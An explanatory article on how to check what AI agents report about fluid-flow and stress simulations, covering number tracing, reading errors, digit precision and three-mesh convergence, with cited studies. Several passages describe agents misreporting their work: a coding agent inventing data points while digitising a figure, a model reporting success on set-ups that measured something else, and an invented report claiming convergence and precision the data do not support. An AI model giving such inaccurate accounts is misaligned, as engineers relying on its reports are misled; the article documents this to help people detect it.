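# Checking what AI agents report about CFD and stress simulations

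## What a simulation produces and what a report says about it

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the numerical calculation of fluid flow, such as the air around a car or the water in a pump. Finite element analysis (FEA) is the usual numerical method for calculating stress and deformation in solid parts. Both methods divide the fluid or solid into a mesh of small cells and solve the equations of physics approximately on that mesh. Engineers use them to judge a design before building it, and their judgement is often based on a short written report, because few readers open the solver's files.

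Language models now do much of this work. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to write the solver's input, run the solver, read the output and write the report. The raw data are the files the solver wrote. The report can disagree with the raw data even when the simulation is sound, and a reader has to know roughly what a simulation takes in and produces to notice this.

### Inputs and output files

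An FEA run starts from a body's shape, material, loads and supports. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models can write finite element code, describes the steps that follow. The program splits the body into elements that meet at points called nodes. It assumes a simple pattern of displacement inside each element, calculates each element's stiffness by numerical integration, and assembles the results into one large system of algebraic equations. Solving the system gives the displacement of every node, and the program derives the stresses from those displacements.

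The manual of CalculiX, a free FEA solver, includes a worked example of a steel beam 8 m long and 1 m square, fixed at one end, with a sideways force of 9 meganewtons (MN) at the other. The input is a plain text file that lists the coordinates of 261 nodes, the 32 elements that connect them, the nodes that cannot move, the steel's properties (210000 for stiffness and 0.3 for how much it thins when stretched), and a load of 1 on each of nine nodes. The file gives no units for any of these numbers. According to the manual, "Finite element programs do not know any units", and each load of 1 means 1 MN only because the person who wrote the file used metres and meganewtons throughout. The density of steel is 7800 in metres, kilograms and seconds, and 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ in millimetres, newtons and seconds, and the solver will accept either number in a file that uses either set of units.

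For this beam, CalculiX writes two result files. One holds the stresses at the integration points, the places inside each element where the program evaluates them. The other, meant for plotting, holds stresses extrapolated to the nodes and averaged where elements meet. The nodal values are less accurate, according to the CalculiX documentation, and in a metal that has begun to yield they may not lie on the stress–strain curve the user supplied. The commercial solver Abaqus can output the same stress at integration points, at the element's centre, averaged at nodes or extrapolated to nodes. A single run can therefore give several values for "the peak stress".

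Reaction forces are the forces the supports exert in response to the load. They must balance the applied load, so comparing the two is an easy check on the whole calculation. But the solver writes reaction forces only if the input file specifies them, and the beam's input file specifies only displacements and stresses.

CFD input contains the same kinds of information, arranged differently. OpenFOAM is a widely used free solver, and its *Case structure* page describes a case as a folder with three parts: numerical settings, constants and starting fields. The constants include the mesh and the fluid's viscosity, as the Swedish training centre ENCCS explains, and the starting fields include the boundary conditions, such as the speed at the inlet and the pressure at the outlet. A run adds a folder of results for each saved time or iteration, with the velocity and pressure in every cell. It can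 also produce force histories, which are tables of the force on a surface as the calculation proceeds, and a log of residuals. A residual measures how far the current values are from satisfying the equations as written for that mesh. Low residuals mean that the solver has nearly solved those equations, but a finer mesh may still give a different answer.

### The quantities a report quotes

Stress at a point in a solid has six components. The von Mises stress condenses them into one number:

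σ_vM = √( ½ [ (σ₁ − σ₂)² + (σ₂ − σ₃)² + (σ₃ − σ₁)² ] )

Here σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are the principal stresses, the direct pulls or pushes along the three perpendicular directions in which no shear acts. For a bar in plain tension, the formula gives the tensile stress. It is useful because ductile metals start to deform permanently roughly when the von Mises stress reaches the yield strength, which a laboratory measures by pulling a sample. The formula discards the sign of the stress, so a strut in compression has the same von Mises stress as one in equal tension, though only the compressed strut can buckle.

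The drag coefficient does a similar job for flow. NASA's *Drag Coefficient* page defines it as the drag force D divided by the dynamic pressure and a reference area:

C_d = D / (½ ρ V² A)

where ρ is the fluid's density, V its speed and A the area. The area is a matter of choice. Wing area and frontal area give different coefficients for the same drag, which is why NASA asks aerodynamicists to state the one they used. In OpenFOAM the user types in the speed, the area and the drag direction. The sample settings in OpenFOAM's *Force coefficients* page are 30 m/s and 1.75 m², and the sample output is a C_d of 0.420059. Had the user entered half the correct area, the coefficient would have come out twice as large, with just as many digits and from a perfectly good flow field.

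Whoever reports on a history must also choose which of its values to quote. In a sample log from the software company Altair, one run's drag coefficient is 0.0060 at the last step, 0.0111 on average and 0.5157 at its maximum. The maximum presumably comes from the start of the run, before the flow settled. The log prints each value to about twelve decimal places.

A load case is one combination of loads and supports under which a design must be checked. In Wilke (2026), *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, nine agents analysed a steel shelf bracket from a single photograph and defined two load cases, with 200 newtons spread along the arm in the first and applied at its tip in the second. The bending stress at the corner was 480 megapascals (MPa) in the first case and 960 MPa in the second, so a reported stress is ambiguous unless the report also gives the load case.

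ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, defines verification as checking whether the program solved the equations correctly, and validation as comparing the model with real measurements, according to Machine Design. For example, an engineer can verify a stress result by refining the mesh to see whether the stress changes, and validate it by gluing a strain gauge to the bracket and loading it. A model with the wrong load can pass every verification check, and an agent that has only the solver's files cannot validate the model.

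### The agent's path from request to report

*CFDAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assigns preparation, solving and post-processing to three separate agents. Other systems use either a single agent or nine. The work runs in much the same order in each system, and every stage loses or adds some information.

Requests are nearly always incomplete, so the first addition comes before any file exists. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows a language model's answer to a one-sentence request for a model of a cube under compression. The model returned a finished script of 193 lines. It had chosen the cube's size (10 mm) and material (steel), the amount of compression (0.5 mm) and a fully fixed base, none of which the request specified. The MarkovSim system instead asks the engineer about such details before it builds anything.

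Wilke's agents had to add far more because they had only a photograph. They took the 200 newton load from typical household shelving and the yield strength of 200 MPa from the part's appearance. They estimated the arm at 125 mm and the thickness at 2.5 mm; Wilke later measured 150 mm and 3.0 mm. Both estimates were 17% low, outside the ±15% band the agents had given them. The two errors partly cancel in the bending stress, and the agents' hand formula gives 400 MPa instead of 480 MPa with the measured dimensions. A reader of the finished report could not have known this without measuring the part.

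Next, the agent turns the description into solver input. According to Wilke, many agent errors, including mismatched units and invented values, occur during this conversion from free text to structured data. Information also gets lost when one agent passes work to another. In MarkovSim, the agent that builds the model receives the approved plan but not the original specification, so it lacks any detail the plan omits unless it asks.

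Then the solver runs, often more than once. If a run fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the input and tries again. In one MarkovSim run, marking the edges and points needed for the supports and loads took four attempts. Any of these edits can change the model as well as fix the error, so only the final input file reliably records what the solver solved. The solver also discards every quantity that nobody requested.

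The largest loss of information comes at extraction, when the agent reduces a field of perhaps a million values to a few numbers. It can do this with a script, which returns an exact value for the location, time and version of the stress it selects. Wilke's bracket had 171,504 nodes, and a script that selected the maximum stress in the basic run would have returned 1651 MPa. That value was at the edge of a screw hole, where the idealised support creates a singularity, a point at which the computed stress keeps rising as the mesh gets finer. The agents set it aside and based their assessment on the 480 MPa at the corner.

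An agent can instead inspect an image of the result. Lei and colleagues have their agent do this for spatial matters that are hard to judge from numbers, such as the direction of a load, and read numerical properties directly from the model. This division seems right, because a colour on a stress plot stands for a range of values, so a figure read off it is an estimate even if the agent reports it to several decimal places.

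In an experiment reported in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), an agent's predictions closely followed the numbers extracted from its simulations, even when those numbers were false. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was redesigning a stent, the small metal tube that holds an artery open. It received a text digest of each simulation and could analyse the full fields with its own code. In one test the researchers shuffled the strains among similar bends of the stent and moved the fields to match. The agent then named the three bends it expected to be most strained in each of six new designs. Of these 18 bends, 14 were among the five most strained in their design according to the false results, and one was among the five most strained according to the true results. The agent could not have detected the swap, and it reasoned sensibly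 from the numbers it had. A script that opens the wrong file would presumably mislead it in the same way.

Finally, the agent writes the prose. At this step it tends to leave out the location of the peak, the load case and the mesh, and to add interpretation, such as a rounding, a percentage, a comparison with some limit or a verdict. Wilke's agents set the allowable stress, the value a design may reach, at the yield strength divided by 1.5, or 133 MPa. Their thicker redesign reached 156.6 MPa, and their table listed it as a conditional pass. The 156.6 MPa figure was based on data from the solver, but the agent added the word "conditional".

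### How capable the agents are

By late 2026 agents can carry out this whole sequence, and they no longer need much specialised tooling to do it. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, September 2026) compared general coding agents with systems built for computer-aided engineering (CAE). On FoamBench, a set of 110 OpenFOAM cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary coding tool solved 106, or 96.4%. The specialised system's published score was 88.2%. Three other general agents reached 92.5%, 89.3% and 77.2%.

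Some of that lead may come from newer models, because Shi and Zhang took the specialised system's score from the original paper and did not rerun it. They also ran each configuration only once. The cases derive from OpenFOAM's official tutorials, and the winning agent had to read the closest tutorial first. Without tutorials, it solved 80.9% of the cases.

Shi and Zhang's warning about benchmarks matters more to someone reading a report. Most suites count a case as a success if the code runs, and some also use a language model's opinion. Shi and Zhang list ten suites and credit only FoamBench and FEABench with checking the result numerically. On FoamBench, they saw gaps of roughly 20 points between a score for running and a score for correct fields. All four general agents got 12 out of 12 on a suite that requires only a completed run, but the best got 5 out of 15 on FEABench, where the answer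 must fall within 10% of a reference value.

Later results are stronger. Using a model from 2025, MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs on six FEA problems, also with a 10% tolerance. Starostina and colleagues' agent cut the stent's strain measure by 32% in 15 simulations by adjusting a design defined by about 1650 values, but people still set up the simulation. When the team had six models write a set-up for a simple bar, five produced a working study in most sessions. The weakest model accepted set-ups that measured something else, and it reported success.

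These scores are all based on fields, numbers or designs, not on the sentences an engineer would read. In the FoamBench test, Shi and Zhang told the agent that it did not need to write a summary.

### An example: the bracket

Consider an invented case. An agent has analysed a bracket on three meshes, each twice as fine as the last. The material's yield strength is 276 MPa, and the design rules require a factor of safety of 1.5, meaning that strength divided by computed stress must be at least that. The solver's files contain these peaks:

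| Mesh | Relative element size | Peak von Mises stress (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4 | 171.0 |
| Medium | 2 | 195.0 |
| Fine | 1 | 212.4 |

The agent's report reads: "Peak von Mises stress is 212.40 MPa, a 30% safety margin. The mesh is converged and the bracket is within limits."

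## Tracing each reported number to the solver's output

The first step in checking a report is to find out where each number came from. For a simulation result, a complete trace lists the file, the run that wrote it, the load case, the time step, the location, the component and the unit, so someone else can open the file and look up the same value. If nobody can trace a number, an engineer can't tell whether it is right.

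The bracket report gives the peak von Mises stress as "212.40 MPa", which includes the component and the unit. The run is easy to identify because only the fine mesh has a peak of 212.4 MPa, and a static analysis has no time step. The file, load case and location are missing. The location matters most here because the peak may be a singularity like the one in Wilke's bracket. No solver file contains the final zero in 212.40 or the "30%". The agent calculated the percentage, so its trace has to consist of the input values and the formula.

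### Reading errors

An agent can copy a value exactly and still report the wrong quantity. This table gives an invented example of each common error.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong file or stale run | The agent thickens a part and reruns the solver, but its script opens the old result: 212.4 MPa before and after | The value matches an earlier run, or the result file is older than the input file |
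| Wrong component | The report gives 150 MPa as the von Mises stress, but that is the largest principal stress | Recalculating from the principal stresses gives 187 MPa |
| Nodal average for element peak | Four elements have 240, 210, 190 and 160 MPa at a shared node; the report gives a peak of 200 MPa | The element-by-element output contains higher values |
| Mean for maximum | A wall averages 64 °C and its hottest cell is at 91 °C; the report gives 64 °C against a limit of 80 °C | The extraction command takes an average, and the field's range extends well above the value |
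| Last time step for time average | A lift coefficient swings between −0.33 and 0.33 around zero; the report gives 0.21 | The value equals the last row of the force history |
| Wrong unit | A pressure of 50,000 Pa becomes "50 Pa" | The value is out by a factor of 1000, or by the fluid's density |
| Value read off a colour scale | The report gives 212 MPa for a colour that covers 200 to 225 MPa | No file contains the value, and the agent's log shows that it only opened an image |

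A stale result is hard to notice because the number was correct for an earlier version of the design. Even a carefully written script can report one. When an OpenFOAM run restarts at step 500, the solver starts a new force history in a folder named 500, but a script from the first run keeps reading the folder named 0. *OptArgus* (2026), which classifies the mistakes language models make when they write optimisation programs, has a category for such errors. The program solves the right model but prints a leftover result or a helper variable as the answer, so the user acts on a wrong decision even though the calculation was sound. If a stress stays exactly the same after a design change, the first check is to compare the file dates.

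Recalculating the value shows whether the report used the wrong component. In the table's example, the principal stresses are 150, 0 and −60 MPa. The von Mises stress is therefore √(½[150² + 60² + 210²]) = 187 MPa, so the report's 150 MPa is a fifth too low.

Averages cause trouble because engineers often want them. A drag coefficient should usually be a time average, and averaging stress at the nodes makes a smoother plot. So the trace should name the operation as well as the variable, for example "mean over the last 200 iterations".

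Unit errors tend to make a result wrong by a round factor. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of physics simulations that people built with language models, records a session in which Claude took the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 kg/mol, which made a reaction calculation wrong by a factor of about 1000. OpenFOAM's incompressible solvers use pressure divided by density, in m²/s², while its compressible solvers use ordinary pressure in pascals, as Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ChatCFD*. The language model in ChatCFD, an agent system that sets up and runs OpenFOAM cases, tended to carry the incompressible convention over into compressible cases. An agent that confuses the two conventions when reading results, and reports an incompressible solver's pressure as pascals, will give water pressures a thousand times too low. In air the factor is only about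 1.2, so the error is easier to miss.

A trace can miss a wrong input, as another case from *False Summit and Silent Drift* shows. A GPT model set the speed of gas entering a one-inch tube to 14.6 m/s, and nobody noticed for thirteen prompts. A report quoting that speed would have passed a trace because the input file contained 14.6. Calculating the speed from the known flow rate, 100.5 cm³ per minute at standard conditions, reveals the error. At the tube's pressure of 0.8 torr and temperature of 300 K, the gas takes up about 1040 times as much volume, so it flows at 1750 cm³ per second. Dividing by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm² gives 3.45 m/s.

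### The PHREEQC study

The most detailed measurement of how agents read solver output comes from geochemistry. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents PHREEQC, a simulator that calculates water chemistry, such as the pH after someone adds acid. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could re-run whatever an agent had run and see exactly what it had computed.

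The final set has 158 multiple-choice questions, 137 of them with numeric answers. The wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent has to run the simulation rather than estimate. The researchers ran all 200 original questions in PHREEQC and dropped 42 that had a wrong answer key, an unstable value or defective wording.

PHREEQC writes its results to a main output file, which can be as long as 847,000 characters and gives each quantity to as many digits as the answer options. On request, it also writes chosen quantities, with more digits, to a second file that the agent designs. The researchers varied how the agent received the main file. In one arrangement, the tool pasted the text into the conversation. In another, the agent got a table of contents with line numbers and had to open the parts it wanted. Many agent systems now handle long output in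 roughly this second way because it puts less text into the conversation.

For each numeric question, Zhang and colleagues then checked whether any of the agent's simulations produced the right value, whether that value appeared in something the agent read, and whether the agent answered with it. For the first check, they rebuilt and re-ran every input file the agents had used, 11,007 simulator calls in all. For the second, they searched everything the tools had returned to the agent. The method doesn't need a person or language model to judge the answers. When the team read 58 runs by hand, they agreed with the automatic label in 52.

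One question asks for the pH of pure water after a first dose of sulphuric acid. GPT-5.1 set up the simulation correctly and had PHREEQC write a custom output file, which contained 2.75065. It chose 2.750 without opening the main output file, which contained the correct option, 2.751.

With the table of contents, GPT-5.4 did not open the main file in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. They usually answered from their own files, and they often truncated numbers instead of rounding them. In some runs, rounding the value the agent saw would give the right option, but truncating it would give a wrong one. GPT-5.2 chose the truncated option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27 and GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the main file in about a tenth of its runs and truncated once in 35 cases.

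Truncation caused only part of the loss. Even if every truncated answer counts as correct, GPT-5.1 scores 8.5 points lower with the table of contents than with the pasted text. Sometimes the agent computed the right value but never saw it, mostly because its own file held a different quantity, such as the logarithm of activity (a concentration-like measure), and the agent answered from that file.

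To test whether the agents simply ran worse simulations when they had to look up the results, the researchers stopped each of GPT-5.2's runs on 131 numeric questions at its first successful simulation. They then continued each run in two ways, with the main file pasted in and with the table of contents. The agent could read files and answer, but it could not run PHREEQC again. Over three repeats, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly with the pasted text and 61.8% with the table of contents. Only the way the output was delivered can explain this loss of 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5).

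The team also tried several remedies. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| How the agent received the main output file | Never opened it | Computed the right value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the conversation | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| Table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
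| Table of contents, with an instruction to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Table of contents, with an instruction to answer from the main file | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| Pasted if short enough, otherwise table of contents | 5.3% | 63.5% | 97.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% |

The share of runs that computed the right value is nearly the same in every row. An instruction that named the authoritative file fixed the errors in the later stages. An instruction that explained how to round did not help, and GPT-5.2 still truncated in 17 of 25 cases despite being explicitly told not to.

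The gain in final accuracy is less certain than the gain in the last stage. GPT-5.2 scored 63.3% in a new run with the plain table of contents alongside these tests, so naming the file added only 3.5 points. For GPT-5.1, it added about eight points. The share of seen values that the model gave as its answer rose to about 99% for both models.

Overall scores can also show no sign that an agent is skipping the main file. GPT-5.4 skipped it in 42% of runs with no detectable net loss in accuracy, because its simulations produced the right value more often in that setup. When the instruction named the file, the model's accuracy rose by about eight points, to 81.6%.

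### What carries over to CFD and FEA

An agent working with CalculiX or OpenFOAM is in much the same position. Several files hold versions of the same quantity, the output is too long to paste, and the agent often writes the extraction script itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking at which file an agent reads before it answers. An engineer can do this with any agent that keeps a log, by searching the log for the reported number and finding which file or command first produced it. Software can automate part of this tracing.

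The remedy should also work for CFD and FEA, but it takes more effort. PHREEQC has one main output file with suitable precision, while CFD and FEA runs have several possible sources for the same quantity. The engineer therefore has to choose a source and name it in the request, such as the integration-point file for peak stress, or the force history, averaged over a stated interval, for drag.

Truncation will usually do less harm in CFD and FEA. Cutting 212.47 MPa to 212.4 changes no engineering decision, but truncation can matter close to a limit. Wilke's agents used an allowable stress of 133.3 MPa, so a stress of 133.9 MPa would fail but would appear to pass if an agent truncated it to 133. A more pressing danger is that an agent reads its answer from a file holding a different quantity, because the wrong stress component can differ from the right one by any amount.

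No one has tested whether agents skip the solver's files as often in CFD or FEA. They do seem to skip files even when a question has no answer options. When GPT-5.4 had to supply the number itself, it saw no part of the main file on 97 of 145 questions, and 87 of those 97 answers had more digits than the main file gives. An engineer's report is closer to this format than to a multiple-choice test. However, the GPT models ran without any setting for extra reasoning and are older than the GPT-6 Astra agent that redesigned the stent. The team also tried only one wording of each instruction. Newer models may well do better, so the rate of 42 to 60% may not apply to them.

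*OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use scientific software, describes a related failure in simulation tasks. An agent can solve the problem correctly and run several checks, yet never compare the result of a check with the tolerance in the task. The paper recommends comparing the delivered numbers themselves and assuming that an exported file has lost precision until someone shows otherwise. A trace therefore has to continue past any spreadsheet the agent exported to the file the solver wrote. The analysis covers 168 runs, one for each model and task, so it gives little idea of how often the problem occurs.

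### ChatCFD's summary score

*ChatCFD* reports a "summary fidelity" of 97.4% for descriptions of a simulation's set-up. Once ChatCFD has produced a case that runs, a component named the Physics Interpreter writes a technical summary of the physical problem, the special settings, the file structure and the contents of the main files. The summary does not cover computed results such as drag or pressure drop, so the 97.4% does not measure how accurately an agent reports them.

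Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, scored the summaries for what Fan and colleagues call "summary rationality". DeepSeek-V3 also does part of the work inside ChatCFD, so it was scoring the output of a system it is part of. The score supports the claim that the summaries express the intended physics clearly and sensibly, but not that 97.4% of reported numbers match the solver's files, because nobody compared the numbers with the files.

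The other figure, a "physical fidelity" of 68.12%, concerns the simulations. ChatCFD completed 82.1% of 315 OpenFOAM cases, most from tutorials and the rest variations on them. A completed case counted as physically correct only if its initial and boundary conditions matched the request, its models and material properties were appropriate, and images of its flow agreed with a reference. The completion and fidelity rates imply that about one in six completed simulations had the wrong physics. Wrong boundary conditions, initial conditions and starting fields, which rarely stop a run, accounted for 60% of these failures.

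Fan and colleagues conclude that language models are much better at describing a simulation than at setting one up. A model can restate a request for flow around a cylinder almost perfectly, but the solver needs dozens of consistent settings to carry it out. This seems right, but the 29-point gap doesn't measure it, because the two scores have different judges and criteria, and the summaries presumably cover only the cases that ran. In a report, a clear and accurate description of the intended flow is weak evidence about the flow the solver computed.

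### Numbers from plots and contour images

Some reported numbers come from an image. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Idaho National Laboratory, where a team was testing a simulation of how hydrogen isotopes move through materials in fusion reactors. The team asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to digitise a published figure (turn its plotted measurements back into numbers). The agent, running on ChatGPT 5.4, captured some complicated trends, but it ignored some data points and made up others without expressing any doubt about the result. The researchers eventually digitised the figure by hand.

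An error like this is hard to catch by tracing, because the source exists and the axis labels match. It is also serious, because the team would judge the simulation against the digitised points as measurements, and invented points could make a bad model look good or a good one look bad.

For contour plots, the nearest evidence comes from thermal images, which also use colour to represent a value. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on them. Most of the recent ones read the printed numbers at the ends of the colour bar almost perfectly. Estimating the temperature at a marked point was harder. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 1.9 °C on average, people by 2.7 °C, and most other models by more than 3 °C. Even the best model's error was large, since 1.9 °C is more than 9% of a colour bar spanning 20 °C. The same share of a stress scale from 0 to 250 MPa is about 24 MPa.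 Among the smaller models, one turned 33.5 into 335, and two occasionally answered 37 °C, normal body temperature, regardless of the image.

*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models read ordinary charts poorly, and reports that newer models do notably better. Interpreting a physical field is a different skill, and models are still weak at it. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), Ma, Weng and colleagues showed twelve models images of physical fields with colour bars and asked questions such as which of two cars has the higher drag coefficient. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 29.3. It scored 21.6 on simulated fields, equivalent to about 61% correct on two-option questions, and no model exceeded 30.9 on those fields. A small vision model that the team trained separately for each task reached 76.3, so the images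 did contain the information needed to answer.

Asking the same question again is an easy way to test such an interpretation. In *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents had to load unlabelled three-dimensional data, adjust the rendering and identify the object. Codex with GPT-5.2 succeeded in 40% of single attempts, but it succeeded in all three of three attempts in only 19% of cases. The same agent succeeded in 77% of attempts at producing a specified visualisation in ParaView, a widely used program for viewing simulation results. An agent's ability to make a good plot is therefore a poor guide to whether it has understood the plot.

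When an image is the only source, as with an old experimental curve, the report should give the width of the colour band or the spacing of the axis marks along with the value. A person can check digitised data by plotting the extracted points over the original figure, which makes missing and invented points easy to see.

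## Checking how many digits the simulation supports

A reported number can match the solver's file exactly and still have more digits than the calculation supports, so tracing it back to the file won't catch the problem. OpenFOAM's sample drag coefficient of 0.420059 has six digits because the program prints six, and it would print six even on a very poor mesh. A report that copies all six implies an accuracy that nobody has established.

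The agent should estimate how far the result could be from the right answer and round the result to match. If a drag coefficient is uncertain by 0.003, the report should give 0.301 ± 0.003. The agent should round the value, not truncate it as agents often did in the PHREEQC study.

Newer language models may print fewer unsupported digits than older ones. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a set of materials science problems with figures, asks for the greatest load that a metal rod 12.8 mm in diameter can carry, which requires reading the metal's strength off a graph. GPT-4o typically answered 57,915 N, which is 450 MPa times the cross-section of 128.7 mm², while GPT-5 gave only two significant digits. The markers wanted three, so they accepted GPT-4o's answer, which they could round, and rejected GPT-5's. But misreading the graph by 10 MPa changes the load by about 1,300 N, so GPT-5's two digits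 seem more honest than the answer the markers accepted. This problem involved no simulation, and nobody seems to have counted unsupported digits in agents' CFD or stress reports.

### Sources of error

| Source | Cause | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The computer stores about 16 digits, and output files often hold fewer | Usually negligible; print more digits if in doubt |
| Iterative error | The solver stopped before it had fully solved the equations | Continue the run and watch the reported quantity |
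| Discretisation error | The mesh and time step have a finite size | Repeat the run on finer meshes |
| Sampling error | An average covers only a limited stretch of an unsteady flow | Compare the length of the run with the time scale of the fluctuations |
| Input error | Nobody knows the dimensions, loads and material properties exactly | Vary each input within its tolerance and rerun |
| Model-form error | The equations simplify the physics, for example with a turbulence model | Compare the result with measurements |

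The largest of these errors limits the number of digits, so a very fine mesh is little help if the load is a guess.

For iterative error, the Journal of Fluids Engineering's *Editorial Policy Statement on the Control of Numerical Accuracy* asks authors to show that the residuals fell at least a thousandfold, and warns that even this may not be enough. It also recommends an iterative error at least ten times smaller than the discretisation error. A small change per iteration does not guarantee this. If the drag coefficient is changing by 0.00001 per iteration, and each change is 99% of the one before, the remaining changes add up to about 0.001.

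Input error often matters more than engineers expect. The bending stress in a flat plate varies with the inverse square of its thickness, so a tolerance of ±0.1 mm on a 2.5 mm plate changes the stress by about ±8%. Agents sometimes state a band for their inputs, but the band may be a guess. For the shelf bracket, five of the 11 dimensions that Wilke measured fell outside the agents' ±15% bands, and one screw hole was half as far from the edge as the agents had estimated. Wilke describes the bands as the agents' own view of what was plausible, with no guaranteed coverage, but a reader who sees only "±15%" in a report can't tell whether anyone has tested it.

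An experiment in *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much set-up choices can change a result. The team asked three agent systems, all running GPT-5.5, how the oscillation of a jet depends on the flow speed. One system reported a Strouhal number (a dimensionless frequency) of about 0.019 and another about 0.031. Both values have two digits, but the second is about 60% higher. The gap probably combines several of the errors in the table, since each system chose its own set-up and neither compared its result with reference data. The third system, which the team had built, left the frequency unresolved. Giving the same request to a second agent is therefore an easy way to expose a fragile result. Agreement between the agents would prove less than disagreement, because both can make the same mistake.

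Only measurements can reveal the model-form error. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20 and reaffirmed in 2021, sets out how to compare a simulation with an experiment when both have errors. ASME says the result applies only to a specified variable at a specified validation point. Good agreement on drag at 30 m/s therefore doesn't show that the pressure on a side window, or the drag at 60 m/s, is accurate.

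### The three-mesh procedure

Discretisation error is usually the largest purely numerical error, and an engineer can estimate it from the solver's own results. The standard method is to run the same case on three meshes and see how quickly the answer settles. Call the results f₁ on the fine mesh, f₂ on the medium mesh and f₃ on the coarse mesh, and let r be the ratio of cell sizes between one mesh and the next. The observed order of convergence is

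p = ln[ (f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁) ] / ln r

The formula assumes the error is proportional to the cell size raised to the power p, so each refinement divides the error by r^p. Many solvers have a theoretical order of p = 2, so halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter. The observed order is often lower because of boundary conditions, uneven meshes or shocks in the flow.

The second formula is the grid convergence index, which turns the last change into an error band:

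index = 1.25 × |(f₂ − f₁) / f₁| / (r^p − 1)

Suppose an agent calculates a car's drag coefficient as 0.3120, 0.3045 and 0.3012 on three meshes with r = 2. The coefficient falls by 0.0075 and then by 0.0033, a ratio of 2.27, so p = ln 2.27 / ln 2 = 1.18. If the pattern continues, the next refinement will lower the coefficient by 0.0033 / 2.27 = 0.0015, the one after by 0.0006, and so on, for a total of 0.0033 / (2.27 − 1) = 0.0026. Multiplying this total by the safety factor of 1.25 gives 0.0032, or about 1.1% of the fine-mesh value, so the report can give 0.301 ± 0.003. The coefficient fell at each refinement, so its value on a perfect mesh is probably near 0.299.

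The 1.25 comes from expert judgement. *Successive Procedure for Solution Verification Based on User Needs* (Weinmeister and Sanjaya, 2024) reports that Patrick Roache, who devised the index, chose such factors to make the band cover the true value about 95% of the time. *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Phillips and Roy, 2014) describes a stricter rule, which for a second-order solver uses 1.25 only if p is between 1.8 and 2.2, and 3 otherwise. For the car, the stricter rule raises the band to 2.6%, or 0.008. An engineer who needs the second decimal place might accept either rule, but the report should state which one the agent applied.

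Some simulations support more digits. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, calculates the pressure recovery of an engine inlet, which is the share of the flow's pressure that the inlet preserves. The results on three progressively finer grids are 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79 and the index is 0.10%, so an engineer can quote the recovery to three decimal places, with an error of about 0.001.

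Neither the order nor the index accounts for modelling error, according to the Journal of Fluids Engineering. A drag coefficient of 0.301 ± 0.003 may still be 5% away from the wind-tunnel value.

### Small improvements

Now suppose the agent reshapes the car's mirrors and reports that drag fell 0.4%, from 0.3012 to 0.3000. That drop of 0.0012 is less than half the estimated error of 0.003.

It may be real all the same. If the agent meshed both cars in the same way, both coefficients are probably too high by nearly the same amount, and most of the error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Running both designs on all three meshes would test this. Here are two invented outcomes:

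| Mesh | Original car | New mirrors, case A | Improvement, case A | New mirrors, case B | Improvement, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.3120 | 0.3107 | 0.0013 | 0.3080 | 0.0040 |
| Medium | 0.3045 | 0.3033 | 0.0012 | 0.3021 | 0.0024 |
| Fine | 0.3012 | 0.3000 | 0.0012 | 0.3000 | 0.0012 |

In case A the improvement hardly changes with the mesh, so the mesh errors cancel and give no reason to doubt the 0.4%. In case B the improvement roughly halves at each refinement and may vanish on a finer mesh. An agent that ran only the fine mesh would report the same 0.4% in both cases. Iterative and sampling errors need a separate check, because they can differ between two runs even on identical meshes.

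### The bracket and other low orders

The bracket's peak stresses were 171.0, 195.0 and 212.4 MPa, again with r = 2. The steps are 24.0 and 17.4 MPa, so p = ln(24.0 / 17.4) / ln 2 = 0.46. The index is 1.25 × (17.4 / 212.4) / (1.38 − 1), or about 27%. That is ±57 MPa, so even the first digit of "212.40 MPa" is uncertain.

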